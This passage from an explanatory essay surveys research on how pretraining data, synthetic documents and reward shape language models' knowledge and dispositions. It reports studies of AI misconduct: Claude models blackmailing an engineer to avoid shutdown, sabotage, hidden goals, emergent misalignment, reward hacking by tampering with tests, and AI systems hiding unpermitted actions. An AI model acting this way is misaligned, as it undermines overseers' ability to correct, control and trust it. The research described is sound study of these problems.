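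They then asked the model questions that were not in the fine-tuning data, such as which country City 50337 is in and what people eat there. The model answered correctly much more often than chance. The prompt contained none of the distances and the model wrote out no reasoning, so it must have combined the distances during training.

Other experiments used different kinds of hidden fact. After training on individual coin flips, models could say whether a coin was biased. After training on pairs of inputs and outputs, they could write down the function connecting them and sometimes run it backwards. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where Treutlein and colleagues compared them. GPT-3.5 did worse when it got up to 200 of the same examples in its prompt instead of training on them, again without room to reason. An overseer reading a model's output would see nothing unusual, because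 the inference never appears in the text.

These results are only limited evidence against filtering. The model already knew about Paris and only had to connect a new name to it, whereas a filtered model would have to infer something it had never learned. The tasks with functions and coins are closer to what a filtered model would face, but they are very simple. The hints were also unusually concentrated. GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned on about 5,000 statements about each hidden city and nothing else, while hints about a laboratory method would be scattered among billions of unrelated documents. Even under these favourable conditions, the models often failed, especially on complicated functions.

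Later tests support the same conclusion. The research began in 2023. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts that Berglund and colleagues trained a model that year on the statement that an invented chatbot speaks German, and that the model then answered in German when playing that chatbot. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) tests the reverse inference, from replies to chatbot. After training on descriptions of invented chatbots and then on sample replies, GPT-4o could infer, for some behaviours, which chatbot had written the replies. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this. All of these models are at least two years old, and the stronger ones did better, so the failures are weak evidence about what current models can infer.

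*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) gives an example from ordinary pretraining, using 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, the researchers set aside the sentences that showed it directly and used influence functions to find the 60,000 other sentences that had helped most. On all 15 patterns, models retrained without those 60,000 sentences did worse than models retrained without 60,000 random ones.

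So a filter that removes every direct example of something can leave behind text from which a model can still learn it. The experiment also suggests a remedy, since the researchers could find and remove some of that text. Grammar is easy to infer, though, because almost every sentence in a language follows related rules. There may be no related text from which a model could infer a fact such as the temperature at which a particular reaction works.

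Models can also discover things that nobody knew. They now prove mathematical results that were not in any training corpus, so leaving a theorem out of the corpus would not reliably keep such a model from finding it.

Mathematics is unusual because a proof needs no outside evidence. A model can check each step by reasoning or with a proof checker. In biology and chemistry, several answers often fit everything a model knows, and only a measurement can decide between them. Dendral, for example, needed laboratory readings to settle on a single molecular structure. A much better reasoner would rule out more candidates without such readings, but it couldn't deduce the result of a measurement that depends on details nobody has recorded.

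The need to test guesses by experiment protects undiscovered facts better than facts a developer has withheld. If scientists have already done the experiment, later papers build on the result, and a filter may miss some of those papers. Someone with a laboratory can also test the model's guesses and report back, but this is ordinary research, with the usual delays and failures.

Withholding only some virus families from the protein models mostly affected predictions for those families, so the models had not simply inferred the missing families from the viruses they trained on. But the filtering did not block inference completely. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, which the filter had always allowed, raised the correlation between its predictions and measurements on viral proteins from 0.14 to 0.21. An unfiltered model with the same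 fine-tuning reached about 0.31.

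## Where a model's dispositions come from

A disposition such as flattery is harder to trace to particular text than knowledge of viruses is. A model might pick up dispositions from human writing, but it might also pick up traces of whatever produced its data, even if the data has no meaning, and it might develop tendencies because training rewarded them. People who hope that procedural data would produce a model with few dispositions usually assume that human writing is the source.

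### Text about AI systems

The web has many stories and research papers about AI systems that turn on people or deceive their developers, and a model might take these as descriptions of itself. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training data about AI.

One model was trained on 550 billion tokens of ordinary text. For a second, a blocklist removed about 9% of that text by filtering out documents about AI or hostile non-human minds, such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Two more models were trained on the ordinary text plus articles, stories and lectures that language models had written about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI behaved badly in the documents added for one model and well in those added for the other. The added documents made up about 1% of the training data.

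The test had 4,174 questions, each with two options. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow its developers' specification or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own values. Tice and colleagues call choices like the second misaligned, meaning that they go against what the developers want.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
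|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents described situations like those in the main questions, with roughly 2,800 good and 2,800 bad documents per question. Tice and colleagues wrote no documents for the 1,503 held-out questions, which they based on a textbook instead of articles and podcasts. The good documents helped just as much on the held-out questions, while the bad documents made no difference. The two sets of questions are fairly similar, because Claude wrote both in the same format.

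A model that picked at random would make the misaligned choice 50% of the time. The ordinary model was close to chance, and adding bad examples brought it to chance. It may have had little consistent tendency in either direction, rather than a bad one learned from science fiction. The filtered model was further from chance even though it was trained on very little text about AI, so its tendency presumably came from what it learned about good and bad behaviour from the rest of the corpus.

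Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The model with the good examples was also trained on all the usual stories about murderous computers, but it made fewer than a third as many misaligned choices as the filtered model. Many of the good documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action, sees why it is tempting and decides against it. The filtered model had almost no text showing how an AI might handle such a temptation. When Tice and colleagues combined the two methods, the result was about the same as with good examples alone.

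They then fine-tuned all four models in the same way, on about two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model made the misaligned choice 34% of the time and the model with good examples 9%. Surprisingly, the model with bad examples did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned it clearly.

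Developers may not need to add good examples early in pretraining. After fine-tuning, models made misaligned choices 15% of the time when the examples were added only in the last 1% of pretraining, compared with 13% when about ten times as many were spread throughout pretraining.

The good examples lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability from 49% to between 45% and 47%. The model given good examples throughout pretraining fell further on two of the tests, losing 11 percentage points on school science and 11 on physical common sense. The late version lost only 2 or 3 points on these. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of this may be chance.

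### Characters learned from text

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation for why training on text about a well-behaved AI would make a model behave well. In this account, to continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, a model in pretraining has to predict what each of them wants and would do. It learns to imitate a huge range of characters, or *personas*, including real people, villains and fictional robots. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

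This would explain a strange result called emergent misalignment. Researchers fine-tuned a model to write computer code with security flaws, and it began to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues reason that each piece of flawed code is evidence about what sort of character would write it. In its strongest form, the idea is that fine-tuning works like Bayes' rule:

p(character | behaviour) ∝ p(character) × p(behaviour | character)

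Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model initially assigns a 1% probability to the Assistant being malicious. A malicious assistant puts a flaw in its code half the time, and a decent one does so 1% of the time. One flawed program raises the probability of malice to about 34%, and two raise it to 96%. But if the user asked for flawed code, perhaps for a class on security, both characters would write it, so the probability would stay at 1%. This is consistent with experiments in which models trained on prompts that openly ask for insecure code learn to write it without becoming malicious in general.

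Marks and colleagues think this strong form goes too far, but they cite evidence from inside networks for the general idea. In GPT-4o, one pattern of activity strongly controls emergent misalignment, and the same pattern appears when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters. Stories about AI also have recognisable effects on models. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, it gave the goal as making paperclips, a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. Anthropic seems unlikely to have rewarded that answer by accident.

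The Assistant may not account for everything a model does. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user offers it a pleasant task or a harmful one, depending on a coin flip, and had it continue the user's message instead of replying. The model wrote that the coin had landed on the pleasant task's side 88% of the time and on the harmful task's side 1% of the time. Across many versions of the experiment, the same model before post-training showed no such preference. The Assistant's traits may have carried over into other text, or the network may have preferences that don't belong to any character. Marks and colleagues say they don't know how complete their account is.

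### How early the characters appear

If traits come from text, the amount of text needed to learn them matters to anyone who wants to train on less. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looked for four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor) in copies of OLMo-3 7B saved at different points in its training.

They had each copy continue texts about a character called Alex, whom the prompt described either as having the trait or as having its opposite. For each trait, they averaged the network's internal activity over the two sets of continuations and subtracted:

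persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity with its opposite

If the vector represents the trait, adding it to the network's activity should make the model express the trait even without being prompted to. This first happened after 0.22% of pretraining. The vector for evil was nearly at full strength by about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Vectors from early copies of the model also changed the behaviour of the finished assistant, although their direction later shifted considerably. Post-training had made some traits less prominent without replacing the network's representations of them. The results were similar for a second model, Apertus-8B.

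A persona vector shows that a model can represent a trait, not that it is inclined to act on it. Still, the result is discouraging for plans to pretrain on procedural data and then add a modest amount of text. Lee and colleagues trained their largest automata model on 98 billion tokens of text, about eight times as many as OLMo-3 needed to learn a usable representation of evil. Carefully chosen text might describe fewer villains, but a person can't learn much about human affairs without learning what a villain is, and a model probably can't either.

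### Writing the assistant into the corpus

Developers could add the character they want to the pretraining corpus instead of hoping it is already there. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model add short comments to about a tenth of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus. The model wrote each comment in the first person, as the future assistant, judging the text up to that point against a written list of principles. Harmful documents made up half of the chosen text by token count, and the rest was a random sample of harmless documents. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made the corpus only 0.55% longer.

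Minder and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models with the comments throughout pretraining, only near the end, or not at all. In another control, the model didn't learn to predict the harmful documents. They fine-tuned every model on the same conversations, then tested it on moral dilemmas that the comments had not targeted. In one dilemma, an AI discovers that researchers faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug. It can report the fraud or hide it so that patients keep getting the drug.

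Only the models trained on the comments from the beginning became less likely to choose the risky option, choosing it 19 percentage points less often than the model trained on them late. With a smaller model and a fifth as much text, the difference had been about 4 points. Leaving out the harmful documents did not produce this improvement. However, adding the comments late worked at least as well as adding them early for resisting jailbreaks.

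The benefit on the dilemmas appeared only when the fine-tuning conversations were written in the same reflective style as the comments, which connected the assistant to the character from pretraining. Further training on chemistry weakened the values of every model, though they remained stronger in the models that had started early.

Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining", but their experiments don't support a claim that strong. They used small models and one kind of fine-tuning, and left reinforcement learning for later work. Their models were also trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of human writing, which contain almost every value anyone has ever defended.

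It is also unclear how early the training needs to be. In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, late documents worked nearly as well as early ones, perhaps because they closely resembled the test questions. But the effects of late documents don't always last. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an existing 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 documents that linked AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, while a model trained on questions and answers with similar content scored 40%. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 examples of unrelated instructions. The documents contained about 5 million tokens, compared with 500 million in the late-training experiment by Tice and colleagues, so there may have been too few for the effect to last.

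### Alignment training that spreads and training that doesn't

Experiments at Anthropic suggest that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining in situations its later training didn't cover. In one fictional test, Claude 4 models found out that an engineer planned to shut them down and was having an affair, and they often resorted to blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, whereas the test had the model acting on its own with software tools. The researchers think the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. In a similar test about sabotaging research, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

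Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations lowered the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with roughly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues matched that 1% with one twenty-eighth as much data as the larger set, using conversations in which Claude advises a user facing a dilemma. Training on these conversations also improved Claude's behaviour on a broader set of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations like those in the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

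Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on fiction about admirable AIs. This also lowered the model's blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was about blackmail. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was a weak test of whether the improvement would persist.

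The documents a model is trained on can change what it learns from later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave both the same fine-tuning, and the models ended up with different values. A small set of good answers in fine-tuning is compatible with many characters, so the earlier documents help determine which one the model learns.

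Seven months after the work on blackmail, Anthropic was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reported that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take. This is compatible with the earlier work, since Kutasov and colleagues had also found that much of the obvious training didn't generalize. But the methods that worked in their experiments have evidently not solved the problem in practice.

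### Traces of whoever produced the data

A model can pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in 2025. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it may say cats much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

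If lists of numbers can carry a trait, then removing meaning from the training data isn't enough to keep dispositions out. But Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student generally have to start from the same weights. The simplest case shows why. Suppose that a small change d to the starting weights gave the teacher its trait, and let g be a list of how strongly the model's output depends on each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g·d. A small training step that pulls the student's output towards the teacher's changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of (g·d)g. The part of this change that lies in the direction of d is proportional to

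(g·d) × (g·d) = (g·d)² ≥ 0

so the step can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the output was about. A student with different starting weights has its own sensitivities instead of g. The two factors are then no longer the same, and their product may just as well be negative.

A program that prints balanced brackets has no traits to pass on to a model trained on its output, and it shares no weights with that model. The neural networks that generate Lee and colleagues' automata are tiny, have random weights and were never trained, so they have no learned traits to pass on either. But language models, which can have such traits, wrote the synthetic textbooks used to train Microsoft's Phi models and the stories about well-behaved AIs.

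Even with a suitable teacher, the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it mainly in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. With an addition of the right size, the teacher's preference for wolves raised the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves from 9% to 50%. The effect was weak or absent with a much smaller or larger addition, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the standard instructions that precede each conversation, and only 13% of answers mentioned wolves when they left these out of the test.

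This doesn't contradict the calculation above, which gives the direction of one small step but not its size. But pretraining changes all the weights, so subliminal learning currently looks like a minor reason to prefer data from a plain algorithm. Ordinary text is a more practical concern, because *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that text that looks harmless to a monitor can also make a model's behaviour worse.

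### Tendencies that come from reward

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour in a network that was never trained on anything made by a person. Marks and colleagues point out that the goal-directed behaviour of a program like AlphaZero can't come from a character in its training text, because it wasn't trained on text.

These programs can also learn tendencies nobody wanted. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there without finishing the race, catching fire and ramming other boats. In a later experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents learned to reach a coin that always lay at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the right-hand end, because a sensible reward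 had also taught them to go right.

Both agents exploited a flawed score, though neither was dishonest or hostile in any human sense. Reward hacking in language models is the same basic failure, for example when a model tampers with the tests for its code instead of fixing the code. Kutasov and colleagues say they wouldn't expect their documents and stories to prevent reward hacking in a model whose training encourages it.

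Reward could also give a language model a tendency that doesn't belong to any character it plays. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can imitate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers reward it for answering questions well but denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, no character lies, because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, but the user is still deceived.

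Marks and colleagues expect that much more reinforcement learning could make models less like characters from their training text. They hadn't noticed this happening in 2025, even though developers greatly increased reinforcement learning that year. Minder and colleagues note that some developers already use about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

Reward can spread good tendencies as well. OpenAI trained models with rewards for traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction, and reported improvements on a range of safety tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated this with the open model GPT-OSS-20B. Its behaviour improved in subject areas excluded from training, and it became more resistant to prompts telling it to play a bad character. The effects were much weaker in two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect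 that their training data wasn't good enough for these newer models, which also had less room for improvement. All three models had already been trained on human text, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could learn truthfulness from reward alone.

Han and colleagues propose starting reinforcement learning on synthetic games before a model reads any text. The model wouldn't learn to imitate human liars, but it would spend its early training learning whatever wins the games, which would probably include bluffing if bluffing wins.

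### Less to go wrong or less to build on

The best evidence for wanting a model to have few dispositions is Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of the blackmail. If Claude was following the conventions of a thriller, a model trained on no thrillers would not have learned those conventions. It also wouldn't have learned that people fear the exposure of an affair. "Thoughts on Human Models" and STEM AI rest on a similar hope, that a system without detailed knowledge of people would be bad at manipulating them.

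The opposing argument is that later training depends on what the model learned in pretraining. In the calculation with Bayes' rule, a character whose probability starts at zero stays at zero, however much evidence favours it. Real networks can learn new things, so this isn't a strict limit. But Claude could learn from a few million tokens of ethical advice largely because it already knew what honesty, loyalty and harm are. A model that had seen only automata would have to learn these ideas from the developers' examples, and it might learn a rule that fits those examples but few other cases.

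Knowledge of bad behaviour may be useful for the same reason. A model that has never read about cheating may be slower to think of it, but if it happens to find a way to cheat in training and earns a reward, it won't know that its developers would object. This fits with Tice and colleagues' finding that their model with bad examples responded unusually well to fine-tuning, and with the evidence described earlier that models with little exposure to toxic text are difficult to teach to respond properly to it.

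Training on human text may also make a model easier to check for deception. Marks and colleagues expect that a deceptive assistant would represent its own deception much as it represents deception by people in stories, so researchers could use stories to identify that representation and then look for it in the assistant. If a model learned to deceive purely from reward, researchers would have no such examples.

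For a system that talks to people and acts for them, adding good examples therefore looks more promising than trying to leave it without dispositions. It has to learn about people anyway, and the experiments suggest it is better if it learns about admirable people too. As with STEM AI, the argument for few dispositions is stronger for a program with a narrow, well-defined task, because it has little need for a character.

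All the language models in these experiments were trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Tice and colleagues varied only the text about AI, and Minder and colleagues changed even less of the corpus. Nobody seems to have trained otherwise similar models on very different amounts of human text and compared their dispositions. A fair comparison would be hard because the usual tests are written in English. A model trained on too little human text to understand a question about blackmail will answer more or less at random, and on a two-option test it would look about as misaligned as Tice and colleagues' ordinary model.
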